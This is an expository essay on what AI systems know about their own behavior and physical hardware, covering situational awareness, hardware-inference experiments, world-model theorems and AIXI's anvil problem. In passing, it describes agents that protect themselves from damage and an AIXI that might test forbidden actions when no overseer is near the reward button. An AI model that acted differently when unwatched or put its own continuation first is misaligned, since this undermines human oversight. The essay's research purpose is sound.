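# Behavioral self-models and knowledge of one's physical substrate in AI systems

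## Knowing how one acts and knowing what one runs on

An AI system's self-model is whatever it represents about itself. It may cover the system's conduct, including its name and role, what it can do and how it tends to respond. It may also cover the system's substrate, the physical things that implement it, such as stored weights (the numbers that training produced), running processes, chips, servers and electric power. A system can know a good deal about its conduct and almost nothing about its substrate. Theory about idealized agents and experiments on language models both bear on how much a system that predicts the world well must know about each.

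Suppose a company runs an assistant in two data centers, A and B. Each site holds a copy of the same weights, and a load balancer (a program that spreads requests over machines) sends each message to whichever site has room. When a user asks the assistant what it is, it gives its name and its maker. When the user asks what it would do if someone wanted a forged medical prescription, it correctly predicts that it would decline. The user then asks which site is producing these answers and what would make them stop. The assistant doesn't know either, though if it guessed "A" it would be right about the site roughly half the time.

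According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, a page for developers who use the company's Claude models, a request may run in any available geography by default, but developers can restrict it to the United States. Each response also includes a field that gives the place where the computation ran. This field goes to the developer's program along with the finished text, so the model that wrote the text would receive it only if someone passed it back in a later message.

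### Policy and behavioral self-model

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. It need not be a separate component.

The system's policy is the rule by which it acts. The history h consists of the actions the system has taken and the percepts it has received so far. A percept is what arrives at one step, usually an observation and a reward. The policy π(a|h) gives the probability of each action a after h. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition in a very general form, in which the probabilities may depend on the entire history. For the assistant, h is the conversation and a is the next reply.

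A behavioral self-model is the system's own estimate of that rule, q(a|h), together with facts such as its name, role and abilities. One way to score the estimate is to take half the sum of the gaps |q(a|h) − π(a|h)| over all actions, which is the one-step case of a distance that Meulemans and colleagues use to compare predictions with the truth. For example, we can group the assistant's replies into "declines" and "complies". If it declines the forged prescription 98 times in 100 and its self-model's estimate is 95, the score is 0.03. A score of zero on every history would mean that the system knew its own response probabilities exactly.

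The system could have learned q from descriptions of itself in its training data or from a record of its past outputs. Introspection, by contrast, means learning about oneself at least partly from one's internal states.

### A policy that depends on the machine

Let x be the physical state of the hardware that runs the system: which weights are in memory, whether the chips work, and whether there is power. Let π_x(a|h) be the policy that results from x. While everything works, π_x is the same as π. If a technician loads another model's weights at site A, π_x there becomes the other model's policy. If the power fails, the system gives no reply. This can be represented by letting the probabilities of the replies add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the probability of no reply. Substrate knowledge is a model of how π_x changes with x, and of which x is the system's actual state.

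Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that on August 25, 2025 the company deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. For some days afterwards, several Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A compiler bug also sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Whether this bug appeared depended on how many requests the chips were processing together and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. In the notation above, h stayed the same while x changed, and the conduct changed with x.

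A behavioral self-model can be perfect and contain none of this. Over many requests, what the assistant does after a history h is an average over the physical states that it might be in:

$$\bar\pi(a|h)=\sum_x p(x|h)\,\pi_x(a|h)$$

Suppose one reply in ten thousand contains stray Thai. An assistant that knows the left-hand side knows this rate, but it may not know that the Thai comes from one kind of server, or even that there are servers. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so they have a q in the full sense. But when Meulemans and colleagues list what a theory of such agents should achieve, they set aside the possibility that the environment modifies an agent's policy, which is the dependence on x.

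### The four parts of substrate knowledge

Language models run on specialized chips, the chips need cooling, and a model without power produces nothing. A textbook would contain these facts, and models can learn them from text. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) expected that as language models grow, their knowledge of the world would come to include earlier models, the companies behind them and the hardware they run on.

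Self-location is knowing which of the things in one's world model is oneself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy, in which Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads in a newspaper that an actor named Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a severe health issue. He now knows that Brad Pitt needs the medication, but he will not look for it until he realizes that he might be this Brad Pitt. For the assistant, self-location can be as general as "I am a language model" or as specific as "this reply is coming from site A". Statements like the second are bridge hypotheses, which link a physical state of the world to the system's own experiences or computations.

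Dependence is the fact that the substrate produces the system's future choices, so that they change if the substrate changes. One can know one's address without knowing this. A world model might forecast a fire at site A in detail, and then forecast the assistant's next reply from site A as though nothing had happened. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, has a game in which the physical side of choosing matters. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one, or crack the box and take them all, but cracking it requires a very expensive computation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer picks up too much heat from the agent. No model in which the world receives only the agent's chosen action can represent this game, because the heat comes from the choosing. Whether cracking the box pays depends on the agent's particular hardware. (Strictly, the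 game shows the link running from the computation to the world, and dependence runs from the world to the computation. An agent that does not think of its reasoning as a physical process is liable to miss both.)

Knowledge of vulnerability covers which events would damage, alter or stop the substrate, and how likely they are. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that real agents rely on their environment for resources, and that the environment can spy on, manipulate and damage them. An agent can know what would stop it without wanting to prevent it. Hibbard's agents protect themselves because their goal is to maximize their utility function, and damage would make them less able to do so.

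In the example of sites A and B, the assistant has the general facts, since it can write a competent page about backup generators. It also has the coarse grade of self-location, since it knows that it is a language model, but it lacks the fine grade. Adding the line "you are running at site A" to its instructions would give it the fine grade but not necessarily anything else, because it might still expect to answer from there tomorrow even if the building were destroyed. Another version might have dependence without the fine grade of self-location. It would understand that its answers come from some machine and would change if the machine did, but it would not know where the machine is.

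Whether a fire at A stops the assistant depends on what "the assistant" means. The fire ends the replies in progress there, while B goes on answering with its own copy of the weights. It therefore stops the assistant if the term means the process writing this reply, but not if it means the weights or the service as a whole. A list of threats is incomplete unless it specifies what is threatened.

A model may also learn what can stop it from plain text that contains no engineering detail. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published part of the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. According to the prompt, Anthropic suspended access to two models on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored access on July 1 after the government had lifted the controls. These events came after the model's training data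 ended, so it "knows about them only from this notice". From the notice, a model can learn that a government order can take models out of service, but it learns nothing about chips or sites and still has to infer that the same could happen to it.

The usual term in AI safety, situational awareness, covers much of this without separating the parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists what a system with a high degree of it would know: how humans will respond to its behavior, that it is a machine learning system on physical hardware, which interface it is using, and how other copies of it might operate. Berglund and colleagues give a narrower definition, which requires technical knowledge of how people develop such models, the ability to recognize the current stage of development, and self-location with respect to both. Neither lists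 dependence separately, so a system could do well by either standard and still be wrong about the fire at A.

### One behavior on different hardware

It might seem that a system could work out its hardware from its own conduct. In the clean case it cannot. Suppose A and B use different chips but compute exactly the same policy, so that π_A(a|h) = π_B(a|h) for every action and history. After the assistant gives a reply a, Bayes' rule puts the odds between the sites at

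$$\frac{P(A|h,a)}{P(B|h,a)}=\frac{\pi_A(a|h)}{\pi_B(a|h)}\cdot\frac{P(A|h)}{P(B|h)}$$

The first factor on the right is 1, so the odds don't change, however many replies are observed. This is true for both an outside observer and an assistant that studies its own transcripts. Only a percept that differs between the sites, such as a delay or a line in the instructions, could change the odds.

Companies try to make a model behave the same on any hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google under what it calls "strict equivalence standards", so that users get the same quality on all three. But the model's probabilities can differ between chips even when the quality is the same, and those differences can reveal which hardware is in use. They arise because computers round numbers as they add them, and different chips add them in different orders. For example, if one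 rounds to a whole number at every step of 100.4 + 0.4 + 0.5, adding the first two numbers first gives 102, while adding the last two first gives 101.

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used such discrepancies to identify the hardware and software running a model. They had language models generate random words on different machines, collected the numerical scores the models gave to candidate words, and trained a classifier on the bit patterns of those scores. With a known model, the classifier picked the right one of 18 combinations of GPU type, number format and low-level software 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. On language models absent from the training set, where classifiers had to identify only the number format, average accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. In tests with image models,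 the method could not distinguish two graphics cards, the RTX8000 and the RTX2080Ti, whose calculations produce the same results.

Behavior reveals nothing about the hardware when the candidate machines' arithmetic agrees. When it differs, someone with the numerical scores and labeled samples from those machines can infer something about the hardware, but the assistant in an ordinary conversation has neither. A gross fault is easier to interpret. In late August 2025, for example, a stray Thai word in an English answer from Claude was decent evidence of a TPU. Even a flawless test of this kind would identify only a type of chip, so it could not tell one building from the other if A and B bought the same cards.

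### Agents outside their world and agents within it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) poses the best-known version of the question of what an agent must know about its own machinery. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible because nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, so they can alter her. The paper's example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable environment, favors simple ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In what is called the anvil problem, AIXI has trouble recognizing that an anvil dropped on its computer would end its choices.

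Emmy's position also limits how much self-knowledge we can ask of her. A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of herself, and, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent cannot fit inside its own head. Soares gives the example of a predictor that considers only worlds that compute for at most t steps per turn. Running through all of them takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it also exceeds t, and the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence. We therefore can't ask Emmy to know her substrate down to the last weight, and x has to be coarse, with values like "running normally", "faulty", "overwritten" and "off". *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formally defines an embedded agent as an automaton simulated on the environment's own state, with any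 finite computation confined to a bounded portion of that state. Under this definition, x summarizes the portion that is the agent.

### Three versions of the question

It seems plausible that accurate world-modeling requires a system to have a behavioral self-model, since the system's own actions help determine what happens next, although a system that chooses its actions may not need to predict them. A stronger possibility is that accurate world-modeling requires substrate knowledge with all four parts, since the data center is part of the world and a good enough world model would include it. Or it might require only some of the parts, in which case the question is which ones and under what conditions.

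Berglund and colleagues thought it plausible that a language model's picture of the world would eventually include which model it is, because this makes the picture more precise, even if it didn't improve next-word prediction. They also allowed that it might improve prediction. Precision about the world and success at prediction are different standards of accuracy. Training on prediction corrects a system where its errors show up in the data it has to predict, but its picture of the world can be wrong or blank elsewhere. For example, the forecast "site A will lose power tonight" is true or false regardless of which site the forecaster is running on.

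## Whether competent action requires a model of oneself

Several theorems seem to show that an agent must have an accurate model of its world to do well in many situations. The machine it runs on is part of its world, so one could argue that the agent must also have an accurate model of that machine. This follows only if the "world" in the theorems includes the machine, but their set-ups all separate whatever makes the choices from the thing it models.

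### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose action R, together with the state S of the system it regulates, determines an outcome Z. For a heater's controller, S could be the weather, R the heater's setting and Z the temperature of the room. The regulator succeeds if Z is as predictable as possible, meaning that its entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as it can be. (The predictable temperature needn't be a comfortable one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.)

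Suppose that in the same weather the controller sometimes picks a setting that leads to 19 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 20, and that 20 is the more common outcome overall. If it always picked the second setting in that weather, 20 would become more common and 19 rarer, and the entropy of the temperature would fall. A regulator that minimizes this entropy therefore never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures in the same weather. It might still choose randomly between settings that lead to the same temperature, but this doesn't reduce the entropy further. Without that randomness, the action is a function of the state, R = h(S), and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

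However, a function of S can ignore S. If the heater has its own cut-off and brings the room to 20 degrees in any weather, a controller that always leaves it on is a good regulator, but it makes little sense to call it a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about S, so a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would also count as a model. In his reading, Conant and Ashby prove only that the best regulators without needless randomness behave as if they first computed S and then acted on it, though they might not compute it at all.

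Conant and Ashby define S as the events in the system outside the regulator. In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, S consists of the variables of the bird and the gun, excluding those in the hunter's brain. So even if we grant that the hunter has a model, it is a model of the bird and the gun. Conant and Ashby conclude that a brain must model its environment, but they don't claim that it must model itself.

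Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator first receives information X about the system and keeps a summary M of it. It then receives further information that determines its task, and it acts on this and on M. Suppose that it must act optimally, that it must keep M as small as possible, and that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two values of X justify different probabilities for S, the best action differs in at least one task. Then M must distinguish two values of X exactly when they justify different probabilities for S, which makes M equivalent to the Bayesian posterior P(S|X). For example, someone who reads a weather forecast in the evening but won't learn until morning whether the job is sailing or heating a building needs to remember everything in the forecast that bears on either job.

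Suppose X includes the information that the regulator's own power supply is failing, but this doesn't change the best action in any of the tasks. By the same reasoning, the smallest sufficient M omits that information. Wentworth doesn't discuss the regulator's hardware, but this conclusion follows from his requirement that M be minimal.

### A model that the observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's proof excludes some good regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers all good regulators but uses a different notion of model. They treat the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer decides which combined states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combined states that the pair never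 leaves once inside. For each agent state, the observer can then list the environment states paired with it in that set and call the list the agent's belief in that state.

A thermostat with two states, on and off, controls a room that can be at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is on and cools by one while it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 21 and on when it reads 19. The combinations that keep recurring are (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20). An observer can therefore interpret the on state as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and the off state as a belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs also update correctly. For example, if the thermostat is on and reads 21, it switches off, and the belief assigned to the off state includes 21.

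These beliefs are about the room. The agent's model is still of the environment even when its task is to regulate its own internal state, as an animal regulates its body temperature. Virgo and colleagues do not prove a corresponding result for a model of the agent itself.

The observer also decides where the agent ends. If we count the thermostat's battery as part of the environment, the same construction gives the thermostat the belief that its battery has charge, because the battery has charge in every combination that keeps recurring. But the thermostat has this belief in both its states. Virgo and colleagues call an interpretation trivial when the beliefs don't depend on the agent's state in any interesting way. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and, formally, one unchanging belief about its surroundings.

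### How choices reveal a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can work out the real probabilities with which an environment changes from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent in it. The proof does not rely on an observer's interpretation of the agent.

Their environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities don't change over time, and the agent sees which state it is in. The environment is also "communicating", meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities with bounded error.

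The simplest goals the agent receives are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is an ordered sequence of these, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either fix a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent itself is a rule π that takes the history so far and a goal ψ and returns an action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth and from any starting state s₀,

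$$P(\psi\mid\pi,s_0)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi',s_0)$$

An agent with δ = 0.2 achieves at least 80% of the highest possible success rate, but it may still fail most of the time if the goal is hard.

Suppose we want to estimate the probability P that a door opens when the agent presses a button. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm, then press the button 50 times and have the door open at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm, then press the button 50 times and have the door open more than k times. Raising an arm commits the agent to one of these bets, so it shows which bet the agent favors. We repeat this with larger and larger k until, at some value k\*, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is close to 50P, so k\*/50 is an estimate of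 P. If P is 0.5, it switches at k = 25.

An imperfect agent may switch early or late, because δ allows it to take the worse bet when the two are nearly equal. With this taken into account, Richens and colleagues limit how far the estimate $\hat P$ can be from the true probability P:

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each trial takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the button and pressing it and one for the result, and the arm takes one more, so 50 trials require depth 101. With n = 101 and δ = 0, an event of probability 0.5 is pinned down to about 0.07. An agent that achieves only half of what is possible still gives the probability away to within 0.1. (The formula has to hold for every δ and is conservative for a perfect agent. The median is never more than one away from 50P, so the error in this case is at most 0.02.)

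Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on simulated agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a world of 20 states and 5 actions. At depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which made their worst-case δ equal to 1 and meant that the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

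### Rare events

Suppose that a server in the environment crashes with probability 0.001 each time the agent sends it a job, and that someone always restarts it. With n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.001\times0.999}{100}}\approx0.0045$$

which is over four times the crash rate itself. A perfect agent would bet on "no crashes in 50 jobs" from the start, since this has a probability of 0.95, and the procedure would estimate the crash rate as zero. The agent would make the same bets for any crash rate up to about 1.4%. For the formula to guarantee an error below a tenth of the true rate, n has to be about 200,000.

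Richens and colleagues conclude that when n is finite or δ is above zero, there can be improbable transitions that the agent need not learn. A crash rate of 0.001 isn't necessarily one of them, because repeated trials of a single transition are only one family of goals. An agent with δ = 0 for *every* goal of depth 101 must also get harder choices right, such as the choice between a goal that requires one crash and a goal that requires ten heads in a row from a fair coin (a probability of about 0.00098). If it prefers the crash to ten heads but prefers nine heads (0.00195) to the crash, the crash rate must lie between these two numbers. So the bound limits what this one procedure can extract, and a perfect agent may well have to know more.

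Real agents are not equally good at everything, though. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is less than perfect, then for any δ below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal at which it does worse than δ allows. They therefore test one transition at a time, with bets on exactly r occurrences against exactly r + 1. Where the agent is reliable on these bets, the error is at most

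$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With n = 101 and δ = 0, this is about 0.005 for every transition. For the event of probability 0.5, that is far better than the earlier 0.07, but for the crash it is no better than before. Their procedure repeats the transition n times, so the figure for 50 repetitions would be about 0.01. The examiner also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes.

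Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a 625-cell maze at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. They observe that an agent in a complex environment often succeeds with a completely wrong model of dynamics that are irrelevant to its tasks. They don't discuss the agent's own hardware, but their result is consistent with the hardware being irrelevant too.

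### Random choices, hidden states and short horizons

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never randomizes and that it sees the state of its environment. If the agent randomizes, the examiner looks at which bet it makes more often. This requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tossed a fair coin over every bet would have a δ of at most ½ on these goals and reveal nothing. The guaranteed error bound is also weaker. With 50 trials and δ = 0, it is about 0.11 for an event of probability 0.5 and about 0.034 for the crash. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as "r successes in a row or s failures in a row", with an error that shrinks roughly as log n / n.

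Even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is, its choices still reveal the transition probabilities. The agent doesn't have to find its way, because the goals have no deadline and random movement will eventually lead it to return to the button and press it. It only has to get the first bet right, which requires P, and it may never find out that it won.

But this holds only if the goals are about the true states. If they are about what the agent observes, and every state produces the same observation, then an optimal agent doesn't need to know P at all. This distinction seems important for hardware, which an agent may never observe directly. By the same reasoning, an agent that is competent at goals about the temperature of its chips has to get the behavior of that temperature right, even if it can't see it. An agent whose goals concern only the text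 it receives may not have to, unless the temperature affects the text. (Cifuentes doesn't apply the result to hardware, and leaves open which transitions one can recover when goals are about observations.)

The argument from competence also depends on how far ahead an agent's goals extend, and it doesn't apply to an agent that is only good at producing immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step even though its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability. To press the better of two buttons, an agent must know which one is likelier to open the door, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.002 and 0.001. The proof uses worlds in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal and compatible with any transition probability.

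### The agent is outside the state space

In these theorems, the environment is a set of states, and the agent is a map from histories and goals to actions. No state of the environment alters the map, so the theorems include π but not π_x, in the notation of the previous section.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts the sequence of both as it actually unfolds. A model sufficient for one of these predictions may not be sufficient for the others. In their example, the agent receives noisy readings of a hidden bit in the environment, which it can either reset at random or hold fixed. A complete model of the environment needs infinitely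 many states, because it has to cover arbitrarily long holds, during which evidence about the bit keeps building up. But this agent never holds the bit more than twice in a row. Its own three memory states are enough to predict its actions, and the joint model needs only five states.

According to Richens and colleagues and to Cifuentes, one can recover $P_{ss'}(a)$, a model of the environment, from a competent agent. This model covers what each action would lead to, but not which action the agent will take. So the theorems don't show that a competent agent has even a behavioral self-model, let alone substrate knowledge. A joint model would include the agent's actions, but like a perfect behavioral self-model, it could predict them without representing any chips.

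### Recovering a model and having one

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet all the conditions of the theorem. An examiner could recover the probability that the door opens by asking about each k and noting where the answers switch, but the table's own operation never includes this procedure. An agent able to pose hypothetical goals to itself and study its own answers could run the procedure, but the theorem doesn't establish that an agent has this additional ability.

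The same standard gives absurd results for self-knowledge. An observer can recover any agent's policy by presenting the agent with histories and recording what it does. If everything recoverable from a policy counted as knowledge, every system would have a perfect behavioral self-model, even one that acts at random.

To infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior, we have to assume that it has some. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Without some such assumption, behavior can be misleading. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would be competent.

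### Hardware as a state variable

The definitions allow the environment to include the agent's own machine. Each state can be a pair (w, x), where x is the condition of the machine ("running", "overwritten" or "off") and w is everything else. The theorem then applies to x as to any other variable. If the agent is competent at sufficiently deep goals about these states, its policy encodes how likely the machine is to go from "running" to "off" after each action, to within the bounds above. In that limited sense, the policy would contain facts about the machine's vulnerability. This conclusion does not appear in any of the papers, and it would be equally true of any other machine in the state space.

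Dependence is harder to include, because π is a single fixed rule, and formally the agent keeps choosing actions while its machine is off. We can get around this by making those actions ineffective. When x is "off", the next state has the same probabilities whatever the agent chooses, and when x is "overwritten", the next state depends on what the replacement model does. An agent that had learned these transitions would expect to achieve nothing while the machine was off, so it would plan much like one that understood that its choices come from the machine. It would also have a limited kind of self-location, because this is the only machine whose failure makes its actions ineffective.

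The theorem can therefore yield a practical substitute for dependence only if we build the link between the machine and the actions into the environment ourselves, and the agent is competent at goals that involve the machine being off. The version with full observation also requires the agent to keep receiving states while it is off, which no real machine does.

### Permanent damage

The machine must also be able to come back on. The procedure for recovering probabilities relies on repeated trials, so after each trial the agent has to return to the state where the next one begins. Richens and colleagues use the communicating assumption to prove that some policy returns there with probability 1. If pressing the button might burn down a server that nobody ever replaces, the trials could end permanently, and the proof fails. Cifuentes keeps the assumption, and Lu and colleagues use a stricter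 version. All three results therefore allow for a crash followed by a restart, but not for the loss of the last copy of an agent's weights or for an anvil that permanently ends AIXI's choices.

This gap in the proofs doesn't show that capable agents can be ignorant of permanent damage, because other goals could take the place of repeated trials. Suppose that each job destroys a server with probability 0.001, and that the agent can bet either on the server surviving a certain number of jobs or on a fair coin. The probability of survival is about 0.55 for 600 jobs and 0.45 for 800, so an optimal agent bets on survival in the first case and on the coin in the second. Those choices imply that the risk per job is between about 0.0009 and 0.0012. However, the agent could choose correctly for every server in the building without knowing that one of them is running it.

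## How AIXI can observe its hardware and still not know that it depends on it

AIXI is the extreme case of an agent that could predict every server in a building without knowing that it runs on one of them. It has unlimited computing power and considers every environment that a program can simulate, so it predicts what it will see about as well as possible. But the formula that defines AIXI keeps it from understanding that its choices depend on a machine, so even a very good world model doesn't guarantee that an agent will understand this.

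### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step t, AIXI sends an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which includes a reward $r_t$. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment ν as a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept after a history h and an action. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It therefore considers all the "lower semicomputable" ones, meaning those whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below, and averages their predictions:

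$$\xi(e_t|h,a_t)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e_t|h,a_t)$$

Each environment ν starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. After every percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights.

Suppose a button has turned on a lamp each of the 20 times that AIXI has pressed it. A program in which the button always works has predicted every percept just as well as one in which it works 20 times and then stops, but the second program needs extra code for the exception. If that code takes 15 bits, AIXI favors the simpler program by $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, to 1.

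To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to some final step m. For each action it could take now, it considers every percept that might follow, the best action after each of those percepts, the percepts that might follow that action, and so on. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}|h,a_{t:m})$$

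(Some versions have no final step and discount later rewards instead.)

### Where its own computation is missing

AIXI's future actions appear in this formula only under a "max", so AIXI assumes it will do whatever is best tomorrow instead of predicting what it will do. No environment can change this, because every environment receives the actions as an input, as Alexei's video game does. Like the theorems about competent agents, the formula contains π but not π_x. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

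AIXI's learning has the same gap. An environment gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the percepts given the actions, regardless of how well it would have predicted the actions themselves. So AIXI can't learn anything from the mere fact that it acted strangely.

AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if the world contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXItl, a cut-down version, is computable but, like Soares's predictor, exceeds its own limits on the programs it considers. This problem seems less serious than the missing π_x, since AIXI could still have a rough statistical model of a computer like its own, just as people have rough models of brains. But even with a perfect model of that computer, AIXI's formula would still take a "max" over its own actions.

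### The anvil problem

Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces the best-known consequence to a 2008 comment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", because they can't represent the possibility that an outside event could change their own computation.

Suppose someone builds AIXI into a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. The robot has never dropped an anvil on the metal case that holds its processor. Some of the environments to which AIXI gives appreciable weight might offer a high reward for doing so. When AIXI plans for what comes after, it assumes that it will keep choosing the best action for as long as percepts arrive. Dropping the anvil could then look as attractive as any other experiment.

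This explains why AIXI might destroy itself, but it doesn't prove that it would. Whether it drops the anvil depends on how much weight it gives to environments in which doing so is rewarded, and those weights depend on its history. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof of the common claim that AIXI can't work as an agent inside its own world, and found none.

### Reading its own transistors

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the case against AIXI as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", a fictional defender. Bensinger calls the flaw Solomonoff Cartesianism, after Ray Solomonoff, whose method of prediction AIXI uses. The method looks for the simplest program that would produce the agent's sensory data. It therefore treats the world as a device that sends data across a barrier that only percepts and actions can cross.

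Bensinger argues that giving AIXI more data about its hardware would not teach it that it depends on that hardware. A scanner could report the state of each of the machine's transistors as a 0 or a 1. AIXI would then receive x, the state of its hardware, as part of each percept and would become very good at predicting it. But in his view, AIXI would still expect every future action to result from correctly updating on its memories, whatever the scanner reported about the cells that store them.

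In the earlier example of a fire at site A, AIXI could forecast when the fire would arrive and that the scanner would then report only zeros. But according to the formula, AIXI's action one step later is still the best one given the history that ends in those zeros. AIXI has a model of x, possibly an excellent one, but no model of how its choices change with x.

### Proposed repairs

Xia suggests using rewards to make up for the missing belief. The programmers could lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil, so that it learns to avoid anvils without understanding them. Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning. Punishing a robot near every cliff may keep it away from cliffs, but this won't work if its job is to rescue mountain climbers.

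Xia then proposes a long education in which engineers make many barely safe changes to the hardware. They might put a magnet on a fuse and let AIXI see that its right arm slows down. Over time, AIXI would learn which hardware changes go with which changes in its behavior. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, and they may be wrong. It would also learn to avoid only small, passing punishments, so it might still jump off the cliff if it suspected a large reward at the bottom. And since punishments come only when someone's hands are near a button, it might try to find out what happens at the cliff when no one is near the button.

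These objections are about rewards, so they don't address the magnet. The slow arm is evidence about the hardware whether or not anyone rewards or punishes AIXI. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Bensinger grants that AIXI could learn that damage to its motors reduces its influence on the world, but he expects it to go on treating its decisions as separate from their physical causes. Some people accept that brain damage impairs the mind and still think that destroying the brain completely frees the mind. Similarly, AIXI might expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body was gone.

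Xia also suggests putting AIXI through a simulated hell before its normal life begins, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that a false belief strong enough to make AIXI protect its body would probably affect its other decisions too. If it didn't, AIXI's own evidence might eventually refute it.

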